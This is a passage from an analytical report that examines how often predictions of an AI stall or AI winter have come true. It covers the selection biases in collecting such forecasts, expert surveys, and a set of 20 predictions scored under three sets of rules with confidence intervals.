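Odds here means hits divided by misses. In the illustration the true odds are 20/80, or 0.25. The first searcher is three times as likely to find any given hit as any given miss, so the observed odds are 0.75, a rate of 43 percent.

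Three of the four well-remembered warnings made between 1982 and 2008 came true, if McDermott's scenario counts. Random guesses with a ten-year horizon come true 35 percent of the time. By the same formula, people would have to be between five and six times as likely to remember a hit as a miss for such guesses to leave a record of three in four. Nobody has measured this, but it is plausible. The 1984 panel is famous, while predictions from the 1990s that gave a date for a stall are very hard to find.

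Lists made by opponents have the reverse problem, because they can leave out correct predictions. On Hacker News, simianwords listed Zitron's predictions so that readers could judge his record for themselves, but asked after the first one whether he seemed like someone who gets predictions right. The Reddit post that prompted Luu's review was also a selection of high-profile failures. However, Luu found that Zitron's less famous predictions were just as wrong, which suggests that there were few correct ones to leave out.

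Prolific writers also distort a count. All 2,218 claims in Goldblatt's tally come from one man's newsletter, at nearly five per post. Suppose a collection holds one prediction from each of 40 critics, 8 of which are right, and 60 claims that the bubble will burst, all from one newsletter. The hit rate is 8 percent if the bubble holds and 68 percent if it bursts, so it depends mostly on whether one writer is right. The best-known writers are probably also more extreme than the average doubter. The security researcher Michał Zalewski, whom Luu quotes, thinks that provocative positions attract attention, which then makes the writers more extreme, while nuanced views get little reaction.

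### The main collection of AI forecasts

Nobody appears to have studied how a collection of stall predictions came together, but Muehlhauser did this for the main collection of forecasts of human-level AI. About 70 percent of its 65 forecasts come from three groups. The earliest AI scientists made 5, a close circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s made 18, and 23 come from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Muehlhauser gives 29 for everyone else, which would bring the total to 75. This is probably a slip for 19, since the three groups' 46 forecasts are 71 percent of 65.

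The searchers' social circle seems to have shaped what they found. They were contractors working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit focused on the dangers of advanced AI. The institute had created LessWrong, the website that published most of Kruel's interviews, and one of its founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had been very active on one of the futurists' mailing lists. Muehlhauser suspects that searchers who knew machine-learning researchers instead might have found a fairly different set of forecasts. He found several that they had missed while he was reading histories of the field. By 2018 AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, knew of around 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI, from individual statements to large surveys.

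The collection also has very few forecasts from some periods. Only three date from between 1971 and 1992, and two of those are by the roboticist Hans Moravec, so the collection provides little evidence of what other people expected during the expert-systems boom.

Collections of AI predictions could leave out doubters even when they had published their views. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes a bet on whether a machine would, by 2029, pass the Turing test, which requires it to pass for a person in conversation. The collectors recorded Ray Kurzweil's prediction that one would, but not Mitchell Kapor's prediction that none would. They counted "AI by this date" as a forecast, but not "no AI by this date". AI Impacts has since tried to correct such cases.

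These are forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, so they can't show how often stall predictions have been right. But anyone who collects stall predictions from familiar websites and well-known people is likely to make the same mistakes.

### Doubters who published nothing

Muehlhauser suspects that early doubters had less reason to write than enthusiasts did. AI Impacts' general explanation is that people tend to state beliefs they think others don't hold. For example, more web pages claim that homeopathy works than that it doesn't, although this probably doesn't match what most people believe. Someone who expects thinking machines within ten years also has a more exciting book to write than someone who expects little to happen.

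By the same reasoning, people mostly publish stall predictions during booms, when such predictions are surprising. Leaving out unpublished predictions can lower or raise the sceptics' hit rate, depending on the decade. Any researchers who privately expected a slump in 1970 would have been right by the conventional dates, so omitting them lowers the rate. Omitting people who privately expected one in 2018 raises it, because they have been wrong so far.

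Researchers can underestimate how many of their colleagues doubt scaling. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a May and June 2022 survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. The survey asked whether existing techniques, given all the data and computing power that could exist this century, would be enough to solve any important practical problem in the field. Only 17 percent agreed, though respondents had guessed that 47 percent would, the largest gap between belief and guess in the survey. Most respondents therefore shared part of Marcus's doubt about scaling two or three months after his essay appeared, but rejecting such a strong claim is not the same as predicting a stall.

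### Where to search

The main places to look for stall predictions have different biases, and most of them change direction with the period.

| Source | What a searcher mostly finds | Likely effect on the hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook histories | Warnings made shortly before a downturn | Too high |
| News archives | Boom-time predictions, often in a reporter's stronger words | Too high before a downturn, too low in a long boom |
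| Research papers | Hedged claims about what a method can't do | Unclear, because few have dates |
| Newsletters | A few prolific critics of the present boom | Too low so far |
| Expert surveys | Everyone who answered, including people with no wish to publish | Probably small, but few forecasts are old enough to judge |

The choice of textbook can also change the rate, because historians disagree about Dreyfus. Someone who read only McCorduck's dismissive account of him might leave out one of the sceptics' most successful predictions.

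News archives need checking against the original remarks because reporters sometimes exaggerate, as Mic and Mind Matters did in December 2019. Research papers give the original wording but, like Marcus's 2018 critique, contain few predictions that can be scored. Newsletters contain many, but nearly all date from a period in which no AI winter has begun.

### Expert surveys

A survey avoids many of these problems because it counts everyone who answers, whether or not their views are interesting. AI Impacts points out that answering takes little effort and is usually anonymous, and that most people decide to take part before they see the questions. In a rough comparison, AI Impacts found that survey respondents predicted human-level AI about a decade later than people who volunteered public statements.

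Surveys still miss some people. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who expect AI to succeed are more likely to become AI researchers, so even a survey that everyone answered would lean towards optimism. Low response rates can also skew the answers. Only about 5 percent of eligible NLP researchers answered the 2022 survey, and 58 percent of those who did were in the United States, compared with 35 percent of the main professional society's members. But a low response rate need not skew the answers. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found similar response rates across most groups in a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers.

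The NLP survey asked researchers directly about a stall, which is rare. It defined an "NLP winter" as a fall of at least 50 percent from the peak in both funding and job opportunities. Thirty percent expected one within 10 years, though only 7 percent agreed without reservation, and 62 percent expected one within 30 years. The ten-year forecast runs until 2032. If no winter comes by then and each respondent counts separately, this question could add nearly 100 misses to the sceptics' record, more than all the famous critics combined.

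Even then, the answers would be hard to score as stall predictions. Michael and colleagues note that respondents may have expected innovation to slow, which would be a stall in AI, but may instead have expected a few rich companies to take over the research or NLP to merge with the rest of AI, neither of which would be.

A more recent expert panel shows how easily people can misread such questions. *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, reported a 28 percent chance that AI progress would be slow up to 2030. A commenter pointed out that the panel had answered a different question. According to the corrected wording, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the average expert thought that in 2030, 28 percent of the panel would say a slow scenario matched reality best and 23 percent would choose a rapid one. These figures are predicted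 shares of the panel rather than probabilities of each scenario, so an expert could expect 28 percent of colleagues to choose "slow" and still be sure they would be wrong. AI in the slow scenario is also still a useful assistant, so choosing it is not a prediction that progress will stop.

### How the experts of 2016 did

Surveys about dated milestones offer a better test, because some of the dates have passed. In 2016, 352 AI researchers estimated when AI would be able to do 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay. Levermore (2023) judged that the researchers had expected about 9 tasks to be feasible by February 2023, and that 10 were. Their Brier score was 0.21, a little better than the 0.25 they would have got by guessing 50 percent every time. They would have scored worse if they had expected progress to be 1.5 times as slow or 1.5 times as fast.

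In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded the same forecasts and found six dates too early and six too late. He counted the school essay as achieved and Levermore did not, but both thought the group had done well.

A new group answered the same questions in the summer of 2022 and did much worse. AI achieved nine tasks earlier than they expected and none later. It had already achieved some of these before the survey. A program had beaten leading poker players in 2019, but the typical forecast for this was 2027. ChatGPT, released three months after the survey, achieved five more tasks that the researchers had thought were four to ten years away. Alexander suspects that people answer such questions with a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever the current year is. The 2016 group may have been lucky that its numbers were about right.

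The 2022 result makes that year's failed stall predictions more understandable. Researchers who weren't chosen for their pessimism also expected far less progress than took place, so Marcus made an extreme version of a common mistake.

The 2016 group's good score was also incomplete, because it covered only the first few years. The group's median date for AI proving theorems fit for a top mathematics journal was 2066, but AI reached that level in 2026. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster describes predicting in January that AI would not get a paper into such a journal that year. The forecaster gave up on the prediction as AI proved dozens of theorems, though its exact wording left some room for argument.

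Recent surveys have also erred on the low side. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert in April and May 2026 thought that by the end of the year AI would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR had already measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters in 2025 were about right on benchmark scores but underestimated the growth of AI companies' revenue. These results are weak evidence of how well experts can predict a stall, since no stall has begun since the surveys started. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list the shortage of forecasts with known outcomes among the field's main weaknesses.

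### A fairer sample

A searcher could reduce the bias in published predictions by choosing the outlets, years and search words before looking at any results. The outlets should be ones that existed throughout those years, such as the New York Times, the Economist, Science and Communications of the ACM, because a newsletter founded in 2022 can supply only predictions from the present boom.

The years to sample should be chosen without regard to what happened in them. Taking every fifth year from 1960 to 2020 gives 13 years, all early enough for their predictions to be judged over a five-year horizon. Two of them, 1970 and 1985, came within the five years before a conventional winter began. This gives a chance rate of 15 percent, close to the 16 percent for all years, so the sample neither over-represents nor under-represents the years before winters.

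Searching for "AI winter" would miss every prediction made before 1984, when the term became well known. A better search combines the names people used for the field in each period, such as "machine intelligence" or "expert systems", with ordinary words such as "slow", "limits" and "disappointment". This may find too many articles to read from a boom year. If it finds 400 from 1985 and 20 from 1995, the searcher could read all 20 from 1995 and a random 20 from 1985, then give each 1985 article 20 times the weight. Repeated claims by the same person should count once.

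The people who decide what counts as a prediction should not know who wrote it. Two people could read each passage with the author, outlet and date removed, and independently record what it predicts and by when. Another pair could then add the date and score the outcome. This won't always hide the author or date, because Zitron's style is easy to recognise and a mention of GPT-5 reveals the period. It would still prevent a scorer from counting a vague sentence as a prediction because Marcus wrote it.

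This plan can't recover doubts that nobody published. To count those, someone would have to ask a random sample of researchers every year how likely a stall is within five years, then wait to see whether one happens.

The sample would also need to be large. With 100 independent predictions and a hit rate of 20 percent, the margin of error is about plus or minus 8 percentage points. Distinguishing 20 percent from the 16 percent chance rate would take nearly 400 independent predictions, and the actual sample would have to be larger because predictions made in the same year are not independent. Everyone who predicted in 1985 that AI funding would collapse within five years was right for the same reason, so hundreds of their articles would be evidence about only one AI winter.

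## One set of predictions scored under several rules

Nobody has collected 400 independent stall predictions, but 20 are enough to show how strongly the hit rate depends on the scoring rules. The table below lists 20 predictions, made between 1962 and 2026, that are worded clearly enough to score. They are a convenience sample from famous reports, newsletters and histories, not the result of a systematic search. The scoring is illustrative and was done for this report, and none of the percentages is an estimate of the true base rate.

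The table leaves out Chollet's comment of 2017, Ohlander's half-right forecast, Brooks's prediction about newspapers and Zitron's undefined "year of reckonings".

### Three sets of rules

The strict rules (A) count only forecasts that give a date and concern progress in the whole field. They score each one by what AI systems could do on that date.

The middle rules (B) also include undated forecasts and forecasts about the field's leading approach. Each forecast has until the date its author gave to come true, or ten years if the author gave none. It counts as a hit if either funding or progress falls, and the two winters are taken to begin on their conventional dates.

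The loose rules (C) also include warnings, and predictions about a single method or application. A prediction is a hit if its subject went through a disappointing period at any later time.

The loose rules include critics of machine translation. In *The Future of Machine Translation* (1962), Bar-Hillel argued that the work had reached an impasse and that fully automatic translation would "never approach" the quality of a qualified person's. He knew the field, having organised a conference on it at MIT ten years earlier. He gave the example of "slow neutrons and protons". An expert reader usually knows whether the protons are slow too, but Bar-Hillel thought a computer could never have the background knowledge to decide. He had made the same case in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), so the two publications count as one prediction.

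ALPAC (1966) had better evidence than most sceptics of the period. The committee cited a test in which people reading Russian physics papers were 21 percent slower with unedited machine translations than with human ones, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower. The committee also printed sentences from a 1954 demonstration that were easier to read than the output of four systems ten years later. This comparison is not quite fair, because the demonstration used simple or specially selected text.

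### The 20 predictions

A dash means the rules exclude the prediction. "Open" means the prediction has not yet reached its deadline, which is the year in brackets.

| Year | Author | Subject | Horizon | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | Bar-Hillel | Machine translation | None | – | – | Hit |
| 1963 | Shannon | Neural networks | 10 to 20 years, stated | – | – | Hit |
| 1963 | Oettinger | Machine translation | None | – | – | Hit |
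| 1965 | Dreyfus | Leading approach | 10 years, assigned | – | Hit | Hit |
| 1966 | ALPAC | Machine translation | "Immediate", stated | – | – | Hit |
| 1969 | Minsky and Papert | Neural networks with more layers | None | – | – | Hit |
| 1973 | Lighthill | Whole field, in part | 25 years, stated | – | Hit | Hit |
| 1982 | Winston | Whole field (warning) | None | – | – | Hit |
| 1984 | Drew McDermott | Whole field (warning) | 5 years, stated | – | – | Hit |
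| 1984 | Schank | Whole field | 10 years, assigned | – | Hit | Hit |
| 2008 | Hendler | Whole field (warning) | None | – | – | Open |
| 2018 | Marcus | Leading approach | 10 years, assigned | – | Open (2028) | Open |
| 2018 | Piekniewski | Leading approach | 10 years, assigned | – | Open (2028) | Open |
| 2019 | Pesenti | Leading approach | 10 years, assigned | – | Open (2029) | Hit |
| 2022 | Marcus | Leading approach | 10 years, assigned | – | Open (2032) | Hit |
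| 2024 | Marcus | Whole field | End of 2024, stated | Miss | Miss | Hit |
| 2024 | Zitron | Leading approach | 10 years, assigned | – | Open (2034) | Hit |
| 2025 | Zitron | Whole field (money) | 10 years, assigned | – | Open (2035) | Open |
| 2026 | Transformer | Whole field (money) | End of 2026, stated | – | Open (2026) | Open |
| 2026 | Marcus | Whole field (money) | 10 years, assigned | – | Open (2036) | Open |

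The totals are:

| Rules | Hits | Misses | Open | Hit rate | Before 2012 | Since 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (strict) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% | Nothing admitted | 0 of 1 |
| B (middle) | 3 | 1 | 8 | 75% | 3 of 3 | 0 of 1, 8 open |
| C (loose) | 14 | 0 | 6 | 100% | 10 of 10, 1 open | 4 of 4, 5 open |

The same 20 statements therefore give a hit rate of 0, 75 or 100 percent.

Only Marcus's March 2024 forecast, that the year would bring no massive advance, passes the strict rules. It counts as a miss because progress on Epoch AI's capability index sped up that spring and the first reasoning model followed in September. The other dated statements don't qualify. Shannon was writing about a side branch, McDermott did not believe his own scenario, and the Transformer writer's forecast is about money. The strict rules leave almost nothing to score because sceptics have very rarely said that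 AI as a whole would stop improving by a particular date.

The 75 percent rate under the middle rules is very weak evidence about the present boom, because eight of the nine recent predictions are still open. It mostly reflects the predictions of Dreyfus, Lighthill and Schank. Their record is perfect partly because no forecast made between 1985 and 2011 qualifies under the middle rules. A single failed prediction of an AI winter, made in 1995, would lower the overall rate to 60 percent.

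The loose rules give 100 percent because they can't produce a miss. Without a deadline, a prediction that has not come true stays open, as Hendler's has since 2008. If undated predictions had ten years to come true, his warning would be the only miss, and the rate would be 14 of 15, or 93 percent.

These rules also count some claims that turned out to be false as hits. Bar-Hillel gets a hit because machine translation disappointed its supporters in the 1960s, even though he wrote "never" and computers now translate well. Minsky and Papert get one for their doubts about networks with more layers. If a scorer judged those two claims by what is true today, the score under the loose rules would be 12 of 14, or 86 percent.

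All four recent hits under the loose rules come from one episode, the disappointing pretraining results reported in late 2024. Those results are enough to make Pesenti right about a wall, Zitron right about a peak and Marcus right twice, although AI improved greatly in the same period. A scorer who thinks the episode too minor to count would move all four back to open, but the rate would still be 100 percent.

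### Other horizons, and one prediction per person

Changing the horizon for undated forecasts affects the middle rules as follows. The last two rows count only each person's earliest prediction in the table.

| Version of the middle rules | Hits | Misses | Open | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five years | 2 | 5 | 5 | 29% |
| Ten years | 3 | 1 | 8 | 75% |
| Twenty years | 3 | 1 | 8 | 75% |
| Ten years, one per person | 3 | 0 | 5 | 100% |
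| Five years, one per person | 2 | 4 | 2 | 33% |

With a window of five years instead of ten, Dreyfus's prediction becomes a miss. So do Marcus's 2018 prediction of a wall, Piekniewski's of a winter and Pesenti's of a slowdown, whose five-year windows ended between January 2023 and December 2024. The five-year rule is the most informative of the five rules because it settles seven of the 12 predictions instead of four.

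Extending the horizon from ten years to twenty changes none of the totals. The three early hits all came within ten years, and the open predictions stay open for longer, in one case until 2046. But the same 75 percent success rate is less impressive, because random guesses with a twenty-year horizon come true 57 percent of the time.

Counting one prediction per person mainly affects Marcus, who made four of the 12. His earliest, the 2018 prediction of a wall, is still open because it is allowed ten years. If that one is counted, the only miss drops out and the rate rises to 100 percent. Counting his 2024 prediction instead restores the miss and returns the rate to 75 percent. A rule of one prediction per person must therefore also specify which prediction to count.

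### Verdicts that could go the other way

A reasonable scorer could reverse every verdict behind the 75 percent.

A scorer who accepts Haigh's argument that there was no first winter, and looks only at funding and the size of the field, would mark Dreyfus wrong, which gives two hits in four, or 50 percent. Another scorer might leave Dreyfus out because *AI prediction case study 2* classes his paper as "issues and metastatements", roughly meaning criticism of an approach and of the field rather than a forecast of when something will happen. Without him the rate is two in three, or 67 percent.

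Lighthill's hit is less vulnerable to Haigh's argument than Dreyfus's, because Lighthill's 25-year horizon ran to 1998 and included the winter that began in 1987. If the scorer shortened that horizon to ten years, Lighthill would be wrong too, only Schank would have a hit, and the rate would be 25 percent.

Lighthill can also be read as predicting a change of direction rather than a stall. He expected funding for general-purpose robots and programs to shrink, but expected some kinds of practical automation and some computer studies of the brain to make "very substantial further progress". He thought the most successful programs would be those that used detailed knowledge of one kind of problem, which fairly describes the expert systems of the next boom. On this reading he does not belong in the count, which leaves two hits out of three.

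The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) also includes a reply by the psychologist Stuart Sutherland that supports the opposite reading. Sutherland argued that the work Lighthill dismissed as a "bridge" was the field's basic research, with aims of its own, and he could not see how the other two parts would flourish without it. If Sutherland was right, Lighthill's forecast that this work would fail was about the core of AI. The forecast also had a date, so it could pass even the strict rules.

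Lighthill's prediction would probably count as a hit under the strict rules. He reported a general view among those who had studied the work that nobody in the 20th century would build highly generalised systems able to learn and handle a large body of knowledge, and nobody did. Including this prediction would give the strict rules one hit in two, or 50 percent instead of zero. Including it is generous, though, because the view he reported is closer to "it is far off" than to "it will stall".

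Schank's prediction is the surest hit judged by its dates, but not by its wording. In the transcript by McDermott and colleagues, his former student replies that doomsday has already arrived, because there is "no content in this conference". The two men were talking at least partly about the quality of the science, not the money. Schank's later remark about the "dark ages" was also conditional. A scorer could fairly treat his prediction as a warning and exclude it under the middle rules, which again leaves two hits in three.

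The one miss, Marcus's 2024 prediction, can also be disputed, because Marcus scored it as a hit. If he is right, the middle rules give four hits out of four, and the score under the strict rules, which count only that prediction, goes from 0 to 100 percent.

Marcus, in his 2022 essay, and Zitron, in his 2024 remark about a peak, both said that the trouble had already started. A scorer who therefore gave their predictions two years to come true instead of ten would count both as misses and get three hits in six, or 50 percent.

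Scorers who make reasonable decisions about each prediction can still reach opposite results when those decisions are combined. Under the middle rules, a scorer who marks Dreyfus wrong and leaves out Lighthill and Schank gets zero hits out of two. A scorer who counts all three as right and accepts Marcus's own mark gets four out of four.

### The margin of error

Even if everyone agreed on the verdicts, the set would be too small to give a precise rate. If 3 of 15 predictions were judged right, the rate would be 20 percent, but the 95 percent interval, the range of true rates reasonably consistent with that result, would run from roughly 7 to 45 percent.

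These figures come from the Wilson method:

interval = (p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed hit rate, n is the number of judged predictions, and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. The more familiar margin of error, z√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly for small sets. After one miss in one attempt, it gives a margin of zero, which implies that predictions of that kind never succeed. The Wilson method gives a range from 0 to 79 percent.

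| Result | Hit rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rules, 0 of 1 | 0% | 0% to 79% |
| Middle rules, five years, 2 of 7 | 29% | 8% to 64% |
| Middle rules, ten years, 3 of 4 | 75% | 30% to 95% |

This table omits the loose rules because their 100 percent comes from having no deadline, so an interval around it would be meaningless. The interval for the five-year version includes the chance rate of 16 percent, so two hits in seven are no evidence that these critics did better or worse than random guessing.

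The intervals are also too narrow. They account only for random sampling error, but these 20 predictions are not a random sample. They also assume that the predictions are independent, which is plainly untrue.

The critics read one another's work. Dreyfus quoted Bar-Hillel and Oettinger and took much of his case against machine translation from them. Lighthill and colleagues cited the 1966 American review by ALPAC as proof that the money spent on translation had achieved very little. Five of the ten early hits under the loose rules therefore rest partly on the same evidence about one failed technology.

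Many predictions also succeed or fail together because one event decides them. Hutchins (1996) writes in *ALPAC* that the committee's report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for some twenty years. That collapse confirmed the predictions of Bar-Hillel, Oettinger and the committee itself. The shortage of money for neural networks after 1969 confirmed Shannon's prediction and that of Minsky and Papert. The AI winter of 1974 confirmed those of Dreyfus and Lighthill, and the winter of 1987 confirmed those of Winston, McDermott and Schank. The pretraining reports of 2024 account for the other four hits, so all 14 come from five events. By Russell and Norvig's dates, the setbacks in translation and neural networks also belong to the first winter, so two winters explain all ten early hits.

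Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

In this formula, m is the number of predictions that depend on each event, and r is how strongly their outcomes are correlated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (they always match). If the 15 predictions in the earlier example fell into five groups of three, with r at 0.8, they would carry about as much information as six independent ones. The interval around 20 percent would then run from about 4 to 60 percent.

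The open predictions depend on one another in the same way. If the AI bubble doesn't deflate by the end of this month, the Transformer forecast will be a miss, leaving seven open predictions under the middle rules. A sharp fall in funding or progress in 2027 would then make all seven hits, and the rate would be 10 of 12, or 83 percent. If there is no such fall by November 2036, when the last of them expires, the rate will be 3 of 12, or 25 percent.
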